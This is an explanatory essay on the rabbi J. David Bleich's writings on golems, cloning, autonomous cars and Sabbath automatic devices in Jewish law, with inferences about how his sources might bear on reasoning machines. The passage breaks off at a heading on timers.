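# J. David Bleich on golems, autonomous machines and Jewish law

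## Who Bleich is and which of his essays concern artificial agents

J. David Bleich is an American Orthodox rabbi and law professor who writes on halakhah, the body of Jewish law that rabbis have developed from the Bible and the Talmud through codes, commentaries and rulings. The Talmud is the central collection of rabbinic legal debate and narrative, completed in late antiquity, and its main part is also called the Gemara. For decades Bleich has surveyed new halakhic writing for *Tradition*, a journal of the Rabbinical Council of America. Some of his essays concern things that act without a person operating them, including the golem, a human-shaped creature that Jewish sources say mystics made, answering machines that take calls on the Sabbath, and self-driving cars. No essay or lecture of his on artificial intelligence itself is known, so readers can only infer what his reasoning implies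 for it from these related cases.

Bleich was ordained at Mesivta Torah Vodaath, a rabbinical seminary, in 1957, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bleich, J. David*. He later earned a master's degree in philosophy at Columbia and, in 1974, a doctorate at New York University on providence in late medieval Jewish philosophy. Yeshiva University's *Faculty Directory* lists him as professor of Talmud at its affiliated seminary, the Rabbi Isaac Elchanan Theological Seminary, and as Tenzer Professor of Jewish Law and Ethics at its Cardozo School of Law. His essays draw on both his rabbinic and his philosophical training. The footnotes to *Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem* (2019) cite the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson within a few lines of rabbinic responsa, which are rabbis' written answers to legal questions that later authorities cite.

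A reviewer in Jewish Action counts more than 150 instalments of Bleich's *Tradition* column since 1967. Bleich expands many of them for his book series *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, which reached its eighth volume in 2024. *The Unmodern Jew*, a critical portrait of Bleich in First Things, describes his response to modern thought as "cognitive retrenchment", the sociologist Peter Berger's term for defending a tradition's own picture of the world without compromise. The term partly fits, since Bleich often takes his cases from modern science but decides them on premises that come overwhelmingly from rabbinic texts. When he borrows an argument from an outsider, he checks that it agrees with those texts.

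### How a halakhic argument runs

A halakhic argument about a new device usually starts from a passage in the Talmud with similar facts. The writer follows that passage through later commentaries, codes and responsa, then asks whether the new case shares the feature that decided the old one. Much of the disagreement is over that last question.

Bleich defends the human right to do this with a story from the Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b). R. Eliezer ("R." stands for "Rabbi") was outvoted on a point of ritual law. He worked miracles and even summoned a heavenly voice to support his position, but the Sages held to the majority view. In *The Methodology of Halakhah*, the introduction to *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I*, Bleich takes the story to mean that once God had revealed the law, it was up to humans to use their intellect to interpret it and apply it to new situations.

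The 2019 column on cars has a companion essay, *Of Miracle and Non-Natural Foods*, which shows the whole procedure. In it, Bleich considers food that a chemist might one day make from chemicals alone, identical to natural food in every scientifically significant way. The Talmud doesn't discuss synthetic chemistry, so he looks for precedent in its accounts of miracles. In one passage (Sanhedrin 59b), meat descends from heaven, and someone asks the scholars whether it is the meat of a permitted animal. They reply that nothing unclean comes down from heaven. Bleich relies more on the question than on the reply, because it would make no sense to ask what kind of animal the meat belonged to unless miraculous meat counted as meat.

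Other sources support the opposite view. R. Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk held that miraculous oil could not have been used for the Hanukkah lamp, because Scripture requires olive oil and miraculous oil never came from an olive. Bleich reconciles the sources with a distinction. Something that emerges from a living thing or a substance takes the status of its origin, a principle known as *yozei*. If it has no such origin, as with the first animals at creation, its physical characteristics determine its status. The verse about the lamp specifies the oil's origin, so miraculous oil is unfit even if it is chemically identical to olive oil. Bleich concludes that, if this thesis is right, a wholly synthetic fruit or animal would have the same standing as a newly created one. He adds in a footnote that several authorities he has cited would reject the thesis.

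He does not offer such conclusions as rulings. In a preface to one of the collected volumes, available in the online library Sefaria, he writes that the work is "not intended to serve as a practical halakhic guide" and does not attempt definitive *psak*, the decision that tells a person what to do. In *Lomdut and Pesak*, an essay on theoretical analysis and decision-making, he describes deciding the law as primarily a science but also an art, so a good analysis does not by itself amount to a ruling. Bleich still takes sides, often quite firmly, and the notes to a 2019 YUTorah podcast, *R. J. David Bleich on his 50-Year Survey of Contemporary Halakha*, describe him as a renowned *posek*, a rabbi who issues such decisions. But a sentence from one of these essays is evidence of how he reasons, and it would be a mistake to cite it as his ruling on what anyone may build or operate.

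### The relevant writings and their dates

The oldest material concerns the Sabbath, when halakhah forbids thirty-nine kinds of labour. A device that runs by itself raises the question of who, if anyone, performs the labour. *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol I*, which Bleich wrote between about 1971 and 1977, has a chapter on electricity. Volume V, from about 1995 to 2005, has one chapter on using surveillance systems on the Sabbath and another on automatic telephone answering and fax machines. An important idea here is *gerama*, indirect causation, which halakhah often treats more leniently than a direct act.

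Bleich's main discussion of an artificial being is in *Cloning* (1998), a forty-page essay in *Tradition*, volume 32, number 3. Writing two years after the birth of Dolly, the sheep that scientists in Scotland had cloned from an adult cell, he considers whether Jewish law would allow human cloning and what status a clone would have. He discusses the golem, which he also calls an anthropoid, because making one was the only way of producing a human being without sexual reproduction that rabbinic writers had discussed. They had asked whether destroying a golem is homicide, whether its corpse defiles as a human corpse does, and whether it can count towards a *minyan*, the quorum of ten required for public prayer. Bleich uses their answers as a first step towards determining a clone's status, but warns that a clone, unlike a golem, has a human progenitor.

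Near the end of the essay, Bleich uses "the modern-day golem" to mean the cloned human, and the restraint he recommends is restraint in cloning. The essay does not mention computers or robots. Some of its reasoning may apply to machines too, but Bleich does not extend it to them.

Golem sources also appear in *Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues*, a book whose topics range from divorce and war to cloning. Bleich wrote it with Arthur J. Jacobson, a fellow professor at Cardozo, and Cambridge University Press published it in September 2015, according to Yeshiva University's *Bleich and Jacobson Publish Book on Jewish Law and Contemporary Issues* (2015). In Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), Rabbi Gil Student refers readers to pages 373–382 for examples of golem law but credits the book to Bleich alone.

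*Sacrificing the Few to Save the Many* is about human decisions rather than automatic systems. Jachter (2021), in *Self Driving Cars*, dates it to the Spring 2010 issue of *Tradition*, and it is also chapter 2 of Bleich's sixth volume. Bleich considers whether it would have been permissible to shoot down the hijacked plane that struck the Pentagon on September 11, 2001, and concludes that it would not, since one may not kill the few to save the many. The essay is relevant to self-driving cars because they can also be in situations where killing a few people would save many. With a car, however, someone has to decide the response before the journey begins.

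Bleich discusses that difference in *Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem* (volume 51, number 3, Summer 2019, pages 68–78). He starts from a case posed by the Hazon Ish, R. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), in which a bystander could deflect an arrow from a crowd towards a single person, and asks whether a programmer is in the same position as that bystander. The publisher's page for *Contemporary Halakhic Problems: Volume VIII* (2024) lists autonomous automobiles first among the book's topics.

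This is the closest Bleich is known to have come to discussing artificial intelligence. He writes there about sensors, algorithms and a computer that follows its programmer's instructions, but he does not ask whether the computer has any standing of its own. Searches found no essay, and no recorded lecture from 2023 to 2026, in which he addresses AI or robots as such. One may still exist, and he may have discussed the subject in some of the many classes he has taught that nobody recorded. The list of his other books at the front of Koren's 2024 edition of the eighth volume also has nothing on computing, though it includes titles on bioethics, DNA, the time of death and medieval philosophy.

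Other rabbis have addressed AI directly, and their work is easily confused with Bleich's. Daniel Nevins, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes his responsum on autonomous machines, which the CJLS, the law committee of the Conservative movement, approved on June 19, 2019, the same summer as Bleich's essay on cars. Nevins concluded that a human must remain responsible for momentous decisions, especially those of life and death. The lecture *Artificial Intelligence, Jewish Law and Teshuva* (2024) is by Daniel Feldman and Avi Rosenfeld. The application of golem law to AI in Student's work is Student's own, made with some reluctance. Student complains that Jewish discussion of AI too often begins and ends with the golem, and that the golem arguments rest on aggadah, the narrative part of rabbinic literature, which need not be taken literally.

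### The two golem stories

Student's complaint is fair as a description. A large part of the legal debate does go back to two short narratives.

According to the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the righteous could create a world if not for their sins. In the story that follows, Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, created a man and had him visit R. Zeira, who tried to talk to him. The visitor did not reply, so R. Zeira told him that he came from "colleagues" and ordered him to return to his dust. Some commentators take the word for "colleagues" to mean magicians, and the fourteenth-century writer Shem Tov ibn Shaprut thought the man was an illusion Rava was using to test his friend. The same page of Talmud has a story in which R. Hanina and R. Oshia met every Friday to study *Sefer Yezirah*, a mystical book of creation, and made a calf for their Sabbath meal.

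In the story of the silent man, Bleich argues that R. Zeira must have known before he spoke that his visitor was artificial, because silence alone could not have shown that the visitor wasn't a man who was mute. Bleich also denies that R. Zeira disapproved of the attempt to create a man. The Talmud does not blame Rava or the makers of the calf, so Bleich concludes that the objection must have been to the result. He thinks R. Zeira "undoubtedly" had reason to fear that an imperfect creature would cause grief. That is a confident claim, given that the passage mentions no such motive and Bleich supports it with a story from more than a thousand years later.

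That story concerns R. Elijah of Helm, who died in 1583. The golem of R. Judah Loew of Prague is better known in popular legend, but Bleich mentions it only in a footnote. R. Elijah's golem matters far more for Jewish law because it led to a responsum by his grandson R. Zevi Ashkenazi, known as the Hakham Zevi, who reported there that R. Elijah had created a golem. Ashkenazi's son, R. Jacob Emden, told how the story ended. The golem kept growing larger and stronger through the power of a divine name on a paper attached to its forehead. R. Elijah feared that it would become destructive and tore the paper away, and the golem fell to the ground as a lump of dust.

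This account is a family tradition, and the family was unsure of its own genealogy. Moshe Idel, a scholar of Jewish mysticism whom Bleich cites, points out that Ashkenazi was born in 1660, seventy-seven years after R. Elijah's death, which makes R. Elijah more likely his great-grandfather than his grandfather. Similar reports about R. Elijah appear in Christian sources of the late seventeenth century, so the story also circulated outside the family. Ashkenazi had mentioned his ancestor's golem to raise a legal question, whether such a creature could count as the tenth person in a prayer quorum. Later jurists cared more about whether he had answered it correctly than about the story's history.

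## Whether an artificial being counts as human

Bleich thinks R. Zeira objected to Rava's golem, not to the attempt to make one. He bases this partly on a comment by Maharsha (R. Samuel Eidels), an early seventeenth-century Polish commentator. Maharsha calls speech the power of the soul. Rava could not create a soul, so his creature could not speak, and R. Zeira destroyed it because it had no human soul. Bleich infers that if Rava had given it one, R. Zeira would have left it alone.

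Bleich argues more broadly that Jewish law does not generally forbid interfering with nature. The Torah forbids certain mixtures, such as crossbreeding animals or weaving wool with linen, but he regards these as exceptions that human reason could not have predicted. Otherwise people may finish what God left unfinished, as they do when they turn wheat into bread. Catholic natural-law thinkers object to cloning because it separates reproduction from the sexual union of husband and wife, but in Bleich's view, making a person without sex is not wrong merely because it is unnatural.

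One medieval legend, from a thirteenth-century work by disciples of R. Judah the Pious, is harder to fit in. Ben Sira and his father, the prophet Jeremiah, create a man who asks them to unmake him because he fears that people will go astray over him, as they did when they worshipped Adam. They turn him to ashes, even though he can speak and Rava's golem could not. Bleich replies that this worry does not appear in authoritative halakhic sources, though he allows that cloning might weaken some people's belief in God as creator.

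### Whether killing a golem is murder

Most of the legal debate starts from Hakham Zevi's responsum on whether a golem can count toward a prayer quorum. His argument for counting one begins with a Talmudic saying that Scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. He adds that the handiwork of the righteous is their progeny, so a golem made by a righteous Jew might belong to the children of Israel. Bleich finds this step astonishing, because in its apparent source, a rabbinic commentary on Genesis, the progeny of the righteous are their good deeds, not the things they make.

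Hakham Zevi then rejects his own argument. He reasons that a golem that could complete a quorum would have been useful, and that R. Zeira would not have destroyed something useful.

Hakham Zevi assumes for the sake of the discussion that a golem is human, so he has to explain why R. Zeira was free to kill the man Rava created. He turns to Genesis 9:6, which is usually translated to say that a killer shall die "by man". But the biblical text has no commas, and *ba-adam*, the phrase translated "by man", can also mean "within man" and describe the victim. The rabbis of the Talmud (Sanhedrin 57b) read this as "a man within a man" and so made killing a fetus a capital crime under the Noahide Code, the seven laws that bind non-Jews. Hakham Zevi infers that the verse protects only someone formed in a womb, which Rava's man was not.

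R. Gershon Leiner, the nineteenth-century Hasidic leader of Radzyn, answered that Adam had no mother either. By Hakham Zevi's logic, anyone could have killed Adam with impunity. Leiner thought this absurd, since God had created Adam as a human par excellence. Bleich adds that the rabbis may have meant to widen the ban on killing. On that reading, the verse forbids shedding the blood of *even* a man within a man, and protection does not depend on having been in a womb.

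Bleich thinks it matters more that God addressed the verse to Noah. The ban on murder that binds Jews rests on other verses, and many authorities hold that for Jews, killing a fetus is forbidden but is not homicide. They evidently confine the "within man" reading to the Noahide Code, so any exemption for killing motherless creatures should be confined to it too. That exemption would not have excused R. Zeira, because he was a Jew. Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, reports that Leiner and the contemporary authority R. Asher Weiss also did not find the womb rule in the Talmud, the Midrash or the medieval commentators.

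These objections weaken Hakham Zevi's excuse for R. Zeira. But Bleich says the simplest explanation is that the golem was not human, in which case R. Zeira needed no excuse.

### Four views of a golem's status

Bleich sorts the authorities into four groups:

| Status of a golem | Who holds it | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute animal | R. Abraham Azulai, R. Jacob Emden, possibly Hakham Zevi | It has only an animal's vitality |
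| Human in every sense | R. Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin | It begins life as a mature man and presumably has reason |
| Human only if it can speak | Maharsha, R. Gershon Leiner | Speech comes from the human soul |
| Not a living creature in law | R. Joseph Rosen | Mystical creation gives it no existence that halakhah recognises |

Emden compared Rava's man to a dog trained to fetch and carry. The man could follow gestures but did not understand words. Emden reasoned that a creature able to hear and understand speech could also have spoken, so this one must have been deaf as well as mute, and the law already excluded deaf-mutes from the quorum. Bleich points out that this undercuts Hakham Zevi's argument. If Rava's golem was ineligible because it was a deaf-mute, its destruction proves nothing about golems in general. Emden nevertheless ends by citing Azulai's opinion that a golem is an animal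 in the form of a man.

R. Zadok, who reported that his whole argument came to him in a dream, gave R. Zeira a different motive. Golems keep growing, and R. Zeira feared the havoc this one would cause, so he might have destroyed it even if it was human. R. Zadok also rejected the comparison with deaf-mutes. He held that they lacked legal capacity because, cut off from communication, they could not develop intellectually, whereas a golem starts as an adult. (Halakhic writers since the nineteenth century have questioned the old presumption about deaf people, as Grossman notes.)

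According to R. Zadok, a golem lacks "a portion of God from above", the source of speech. Bleich understands him to mean that it has no soul, receives no reward or punishment after death, and is not among the "children of Israel" to whom the commandments are addressed. "Human in every sense" is therefore too strong a description of it. Bleich thinks R. Zadok also seems to accept that a golem is a Jew. Grossman thinks R. Zadok gives it the status of a non-Jewish human and grants its Jewishness only for the sake of argument.

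Leiner's test is whether a being has the power of speech, which a mute person has but cannot use because of a physical impediment. Rava's creature lacked the power itself. Leiner thought that a maker free of sin could create a complete man, who would count towards a quorum like anyone else. Rosen's position is at the other extreme. Bleich remarks that, taken literally, it might permit someone to cut a golem's hair or nails on the Sabbath.

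### Descent and the clone

A clone would be human according to R. Zadok, Maharsha and Leiner. To reach the same result under the other authorities' views, Bleich has to show that a clone differs from a golem, and he relies on the clone's human descent to do so.

R. Chaim Soloveitchik reportedly held that a horse is a horse because its mother was one, not because it has the characteristics of a horse. The Mishnah, the early code on which the Talmud comments, likewise rules that the offspring of a kosher animal is kosher even if it resembles a non-kosher animal. R. Elchanan Wasserman extended *yozei*, the rule that what comes out of a being shares its status, from food to species identity. Bleich concludes that a clone made from a human cell and carried by a woman is human.

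Bleich accepts that if a woman gave birth to a clone from a chimpanzee's cell, Jewish law would regard it as human, though its genes and body were those of an ape. If an ape gave birth to a clone from a human cell, the clone's status as human would be doubtful.

All this shows that human descent is enough to make a being human, but not that it is necessary. Bleich writes that species depends on birth and not on "distinguishing characteristics", which seems to make descent necessary. But in the same discussion he says that the first humans counted as human because of attributes, perhaps reason, that they received at the Creation, and that their descendants inherit the status even if they lack the attributes. He also remarks in a footnote that if a golem isn't human because it has no human parents, then for the same reason it shouldn't be an animal. A strict rule of descent would therefore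 leave it with no species.

Other writers say explicitly that descent is not required. A class sheet on Sefaria quotes a 2003 proposal by John Loike and R. Moshe Tendler that a being is human if it meets any one of three conditions: it formed within or was born from a human, it expresses moral intelligence, or it can have offspring with a human. The sheet, from a class on intelligent computers, presents Bleich's four views alongside examples of programs that win at chess and Go.

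### A machine that converses and reasons

Bleich does not make that connection, and what follows is an inference from the reasons his authorities gave. Suppose a machine holds a conversation and works through problems as well as a person does, but has no human ancestor.

Emden's comparison of a golem to a trained dog would not fit a machine that understands language, because it depended on the golem's failure to do so. Azulai's position would be harder to overturn, because he thought that *Sefer Yezirah*, the mystical book of creation, could confer only an animal's vitality. A computer has no biological vitality, so it might rank below an animal. R. Zadok inferred that a golem had reason merely from its creation as an adult, and a machine that visibly reasons offers better evidence. But he was thinking of a human body with a righteous maker, and his argument may not work without them.

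Maharsha and Leiner think speech matters because of the soul behind it, so a machine's ability to talk may not make it human even on their views, which look the most favourable to it. If a mute person can have the faculty of speech without using it, perhaps a machine can produce speech without having the faculty. Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, argues that since the success of large language models, conversation can no longer establish human-level consciousness, which he equates with the soul. He suggests that R. Zeira either had a supernatural way of detecting the capacity for speech or, as Leiner held, already knew what he was talking to.

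Rosen denied a golem legal existence because of its mystical origin. Engineers work by ordinary means, so his reason would not exclude a machine they built, though it wouldn't follow that the machine was human.

In note 66, Bleich considers whether the authorities who deny that a golem is human would accept one as human solely because it could reason. They never specifically mention a golem with reason, so he thinks it "possible, but not demonstrable" that they would concede its humanity. Navon cites this note but goes well beyond it, concluding that even these thinkers "would agree" that anything with a human soul is a person. Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, had gone even further in *Human Identity* (1977). He wrote that virtually all the authorities agree that an intelligent golem would be human in all respects, and that an intelligent computer conceivably could be. Bleich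 used many of the same sources two decades later and found no such agreement.

Hida (R. Chaim Joseph David Azulai), an eighteenth-century descendant of Abraham Azulai, would reject the supposition because he held that only God can give a creature reason. Bleich observes in note 58 that this makes it harder to see why R. Zeira tried to talk to the golem, unless R. Zeira did not immediately realise that a reasoning golem was impossible. Bleich also lists contrary sources there, including the legend of Ben Sira's talking golem.

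Bleich uses Hida's premise to argue that clones are human. A clone would undoubtedly have reason, so God must have created it, with human cooperation, and it must be human. By the same premise, a machine either only appears to reason or has been given reason by God through its engineers. Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, defended something like the second possibility in 1950. Navon quotes his reply to religious critics that people who build thinking machines would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Bleich's remarks on clones do not settle which possibility is correct, because it is disputed whether a machine, unlike a clone, would have reason.

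The analogy with a golem is weakest when it comes to bodies. In Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster*, Gil Student starts from a slightly different list in Bleich's later book, where a golem may be a Jew, a non-Jewish person, an animal or an inanimate object. Student compares a chatbot to an inanimate object because it has no body, does not move and has no biological vitality. Rosenfeld had anticipated this objection, arguing that a child of human parents is human whatever its shape, so shape should not matter for an artificial being either if human manufacture can take the place of human parentage. But the misshapen child is human because of its parents, so the rule gives no reason to ignore shape once parentage is set aside.

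The comparison with a clone does not support counting a machine as human either, because nothing in a computer corresponds to the human cell. Software could be said to "proceed from" its programmers, a phrase from Bleich's account of *yozei*, but only in the sense that a chair proceeds from a carpenter, which does not make the chair human.

### How much the golem sources can prove

In his Jewish Link essay, Student makes the more basic objection that no argument about golems, whatever its conclusion, meets the standards of normal halakhic argument. Hakham Zevi's reasoning illustrates the problem, since it sets a saying about the righteous and their progeny against a story about what one rabbi did. Still, Bleich notes that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard guide to daily observance, cites Hakham Zevi on whether a golem may join a quorum.

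Student would keep the golem sources because he thinks they help people ask how to treat beings that fit no legal category. R. Isaiah Horowitz, a seventeenth-century authority, defended Joseph's brothers against charges of eating live animals and misbehaving with women by suggesting that the animals and women were mystical creations. Student writes in Jewish Link that if this were a general rule, it would be moral to assault a lifelike robot, which he finds unlikely. He tentatively proposes that rational laws, such as those against murder and theft, both bind artificial beings and protect them.

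At one point Bleich makes only a modest claim for this literature, calling it "instructive for purposes of establishing an attitudinal framework" for cloning. But elsewhere in the essay he says that it demonstrates the "unassailability" of a clone's humanity according to three of his authorities. Student's objection weakens that conclusion only to a limited extent, because ordinary law about births and animals also supports the clone's status. A machine has no such support, so the objection is much more serious for anyone who extends the golem argument to AI.

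Grossman asks about AI directly, using many of the same texts to consider whether people can create human-level intelligence, whether they should, and what status it would have. He doesn't settle on one answer, but shows why the answer could matter in court. In halakhah an owner pays for damage by an ox but not by a slave, because a slave has a mind and could burn a neighbour's grain just to make the master pay. Grossman suggests that the owner of a truly intelligent machine might escape liability for the same reason, though he sees a strong public-safety argument for making someone pay. In Jewish Vues, Student classes present chatbots as objects but still favours holding owners liable, because the harm chatbots cause is increasingly common.

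### What is permitted may still be unwise

Bleich's final lesson from the golem literature is that rabbis did not encourage everything they failed to prohibit. In a Talmudic story, R. Eliezer frees a slave to complete a quorum. Hida believed that R. Eliezer could have made a golem instead but refrained out of piety. Many scholars also avoided practical mysticism because they feared that a procedure might go wrong, be misused, or become known to unworthy people. Bleich sees the same dangers in human cloning and recommends similar restraint.

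Bleich's main worry about cloning is harm to the child. He adopts the ethicist Paul Ramsey's argument that nobody should choose risks for another person in the act of giving that person life. The Talmud advises against marrying into a family with a history of epilepsy or leprosy. Bleich does not think this advice bans cloning, but he takes it as evidence that the Sages would have disapproved. He doesn't think infertility justifies the risk. He would allow cloning in rare cases, such as when a child with leukaemia will die without a bone marrow transplant and the family has no compatible donor. A clone of the child would be a match. He also welcomes the cloning of tissues and organs for transplants.

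Bleich also mentions dangers to society at large: a surplus of one sex, confusion among identical people, and personal preferences that upset the distribution of physical traits and talents. For these reasons, all specific to cloning, he says that society has "both the right and the obligation" to regulate experiments aimed at cloning humans, so that people use the technique only to benefit society.

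## Automatic devices and indirect causation on the Sabbath

Unlike the golem debate, which is about what an artificial being is, Bleich's essays on Sabbath devices are about whether anyone has broken the law when a machine records a call or turns on a light on the Sabbath. He treats the machines throughout as things that people own and use, and never asks whether they have any standing of their own.

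The thirty-nine labours forbidden on the Sabbath are specific creative acts, such as writing, sewing and dyeing, rather than effort as such. The rabbis defined them by the work that went into the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary in the wilderness. In his *Tradition* column, *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, Bleich (2001) cites the medieval commentator Nahmanides, who noted that a person could spend the whole Sabbath on weekday chores without performing any forbidden labour. In *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol II*, Bleich gives the example of glasses that darken in sunlight, so that wearing them outdoors changes their colour. R. Ovadiah Yosef, then Israel's Sephardic chief rabbi, permitted them because dyeing for the Tabernacle meant applying pigment to a material, and sunlight applies no pigment.

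The ban also applies to people, not their belongings. Stein (2025), in *Timers On Shabbos*, traces this to a dispute in the Mishnah, where the school of Shammai held that a person's vessels may not perform labour on the Sabbath, but the accepted law permits it. A running machine is therefore not a violation in itself, and whether there is a violation depends on who did what and when.

### Direct acts, gerama and work begun on Friday

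*Peninei Halakha*, a modern guide to Jewish law, states in its chapter *Electricity and Electrical Appliances* that the labour an appliance performs counts as the labour of the person who turned it on. Someone who switches on an electric flour mill on the Sabbath therefore counts as having ground flour, even though they only pressed a button.

A person may, however, start the process on Friday. For example, they may light a candle before the Sabbath and let it burn, or open an irrigation canal and let the water run through the garden the next day. Bleich explains that halakhah forbids labour only when the physical act takes place on the Sabbath.

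Gerama falls between these cases because the person acts on the Sabbath but something else brings about the result later. The Talmud (Shabbat 120b) infers from the words "you shall not do any work" that the Torah forbids doing labour but not causing it indirectly. In the standard example, people put barrels of water in the path of a fire, the heat bursts them, and the water puts out the fire. R. Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority known as Rema, allowed gerama only to avoid a great loss. *In Memory of Rav Yisrael Rozen zt”l* (Jachter 2017) suggests that without such a limit people could do all their work indirectly and nothing would be left of the Sabbath.

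Halakhic writers borrow cases from the law of homicide to decide how indirect a cause must be. If a man ties someone up in the desert at night and the sun kills the victim the next day, the killing is gerama. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, explains that the cause of death was not yet present when the man acted. But if the man opens a dam and the first rush of water drowns the bound victim, he is guilty of a capital crime.

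The Hazon Ish applied the desert case to milking. He let farmers attach a milking machine to a cow while the current was off and leave a timer to start it, partly because unmilked cows suffer and farmers would lose money. R. Joseph Soloveitchik objected that, unlike the sun at night, the electricity is already at work when the farmer acts. Jachter replies that the forces that move the sun are also at work at night, and he compares the current driving the timer to those forces. A ruling can therefore depend on which part of a machine a writer matches to which part of an old case.

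### Is closing a switch an act of kindling?

In his early chapter *Electric Substitutes for Chanukkah and Sabbath Lights*, Bleich considers duties rather than prohibitions, asking whether someone who turns on an electric lamp has fulfilled a duty to kindle one. R. Zevi Pesach Frank, a chief rabbi of Jerusalem, was unsure whether turning a switch is a direct act or gerama, and whether gerama is enough to fulfil a commandment. Bleich reports both doubts without resolving them.

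Frank had a separate reason for rejecting an electric Hanukkah lamp. A Hanukkah lamp must hold enough fuel when it is lit, but a bulb depends on current that the power station has yet to generate. None of the authorities Bleich surveys approves an electric lamp for Hanukkah, but they disagree about electric Sabbath lights. Frank accepted the view that the duty on the Sabbath is to benefit from the light, so it matters less who or what lit it.

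In a second *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* on surveillance systems, Bleich (2001) reports that R. Chaim Ozer Grodzinski of Vilna denied that flipping the switch is merely gerama. Grodzinski pointed to the case of the dam, where an indirect act with an immediate effect counts as direct. He also argued that the Torah forbids performing a labour by indirect means if people customarily perform it that way. Bleich thinks this second argument applies equally to taking photographs.

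It could also undermine devices that engineers design around gerama. The Zomet Institute in Israel makes a Sabbath telephone on which lifting the receiver completes no circuit. Instead, the phone sends a pulse about every ten seconds to check whether someone has lifted it, and the circuit closes only after that check. If people always use the phone this way, this might count as its customary mode. Jachter answers that the restriction covers work that people ordinarily do indirectly, and they do not ordinarily make calls or drive wheelchairs that way.

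### Who acts when a caller triggers the machine?

An answering machine connected before the Sabbath records nothing until someone calls. R. Ya'akov Breisch worried about the electrical sparks that a call would create and extinguish. He compared setting the machine on Friday to putting water in an oil lamp so that the flame will go out on the Sabbath, which the codes forbid. Bleich finds the comparison hard to follow, because the person who pours the water is the proximate cause of the flame's going out, while the caller causes the sparks. Breisch also conceded that a machine connected for weekday use could stay connected, and Bleich points out that every machine starts working as soon as its owner plugs it in, which is always some time before the Sabbath.

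Assigning the act to the caller raises another difficulty, because the caller is then using the owner's property to do labour. R. Abraham Horowitz forbade answering machines and fax machines for this reason. He relied on a comment by the Hatam Sofer (R. Moses Sofer) that utensils may work on the Sabbath by themselves but not with a person's help. Bleich calls the comment "highly novel". In his earlier discussion of bank machines, he gives the opposite as the accepted rule, saying that a Jew may let a non-Jew use his utensils for labour forbidden to the Jew himself.

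If the caller is Jewish, the owner of an answering machine may be placing "a stumbling block before the blind", the biblical phrase for helping someone to sin. The Talmud's example is handing wine to a Nazirite, who has vowed not to drink it. R. Yitzchak Weisz permitted answering machines because the caller could have sinned without the owner's help and because nobody knows that a Jew will call. R. Yisrael Feinhandler went further, arguing that the owner connects the machine for his own benefit and that a person who misuses it creates his own stumbling block. By that reasoning, the owner could leave a fax machine on even if a Jew had told him of plans to use it on the Sabbath.

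R. Shlomoh Goren was stricter about cash machines and held that a Jewish bank should not make them available to Sabbath violators. But Bleich notes that Goren's objection was again to helping people sin, not to the machine's doing labour.

Some rabbis disliked any business going on during the Sabbath. R. Shmuel Woszner replied that, by that reasoning, nobody could leave out a mailbox. Bleich concludes that most authorities permit both devices and that the objections, even taken together, could support only a pious custom of avoiding them. Feinhandler ruled, however, that a person who knows that a Jew sent him a fax on the Sabbath may never read it, although he may ask the sender to send it again.

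### Walking past a camera

A guest may enter a building on the Sabbath while a video camera, running since Friday, records everyone who comes through the door. Maimonides classed drawing a picture as a form of writing, so the question is whether the guest has made a picture by walking in.

Bleich argues that the guest's walking may not be the kind of physical act that Sabbath law requires for a violation. He tests the limits of what counts as an act with a case in which several people are sitting on a bench, another sits down, and the bench collapses. The twelfth-century authority Rabbenu Tam held the earlier sitters equally liable, though all they had done was fail to get up, so the force of a person's weight must count as an act. A camera, however, records the guest's presence without responding to any force from the guest's body. Bleich thinks a person's mere existence is not an act, and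 if he is right, the guest has performed no act that Sabbath law could forbid.

Bleich also cites the best evidence against his own position. Rashba, a medieval Spanish authority, forbade women to hatch silkworms under their arms on the Sabbath. The women supplied only body heat, but they did so deliberately.

Even if walking in counts as an act, it may not produce writing. R. Shlomoh Zalman Auerbach, a leading authority in Jerusalem, observed that film shows no image until someone develops it, so there is nothing to read at the moment of recording. He assumed that the rabbis would still forbid it, but Bleich doubts this. On closed-circuit television the picture appears at once but does not last, and R. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, thought that producing such a picture was at most a rabbinic offence.

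Intention also matters on the Sabbath. A person may drag a bench across bare ground even though it might dig a groove, because he does not mean to dig. This defence fails when the result is inevitable. Someone who cuts off an animal's head cannot say that he didn't mean to kill it, and the Talmud's term for an inevitable result, *pesik reisha*, comes from that example. The guest's picture is also inevitable, because the camera never stops.

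But the law treats an inevitable result as fully intended only if the person benefits from it. Someone who washes his hands over his own garden is treated as if he meant to water the plants. If the garden is a neighbour's, he gains nothing, and the offence is only rabbinic. Bleich reports that when the labour is only rabbinically forbidden, the vast majority of authorities permit an inevitable result that doesn't benefit the person. The guest doesn't need the picture, and making it is a rabbinic offence at most, so the guest may go in.

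The owner of the building, by contrast, intends the picture, because he installed the system to record everyone, including himself. A visitor also benefits from the picture if a guard must recognise him on a screen before unlocking the door. For these people the permission needs a broader basis, such as Auerbach's view that a television image is not writing.

R. Moshe Stern thought that such cameras demeaned the Sabbath. He advised a tenant who could not disarm one to find another home and, until then, to enter backwards or at least sideways. Bleich notes that the many other scholars who discuss surveillance do not share this objection.

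Delay matters more if the guest sets off a motion detector that turns on a light. An indoor detector works almost instantly, and many authorities treat instant effects as direct. Outdoor models generally have a delay of fifteen seconds to half an hour, which Bleich says earlier writers missed. The guest starts a timer that later turns on the light, so the result is gerama. Isserles allowed gerama for a great need, and others allowed it for a lesser one.

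Two further arguments depend on what the walker knows. R. Moses Kessler pointed out that nobody can tell which step will trigger the light, so no single step makes that result inevitable. R. Eliezer Falk held that someone unaware of the detector does nothing wrong, and that a bystander need not warn him.

### Timers and Feinstein's objection

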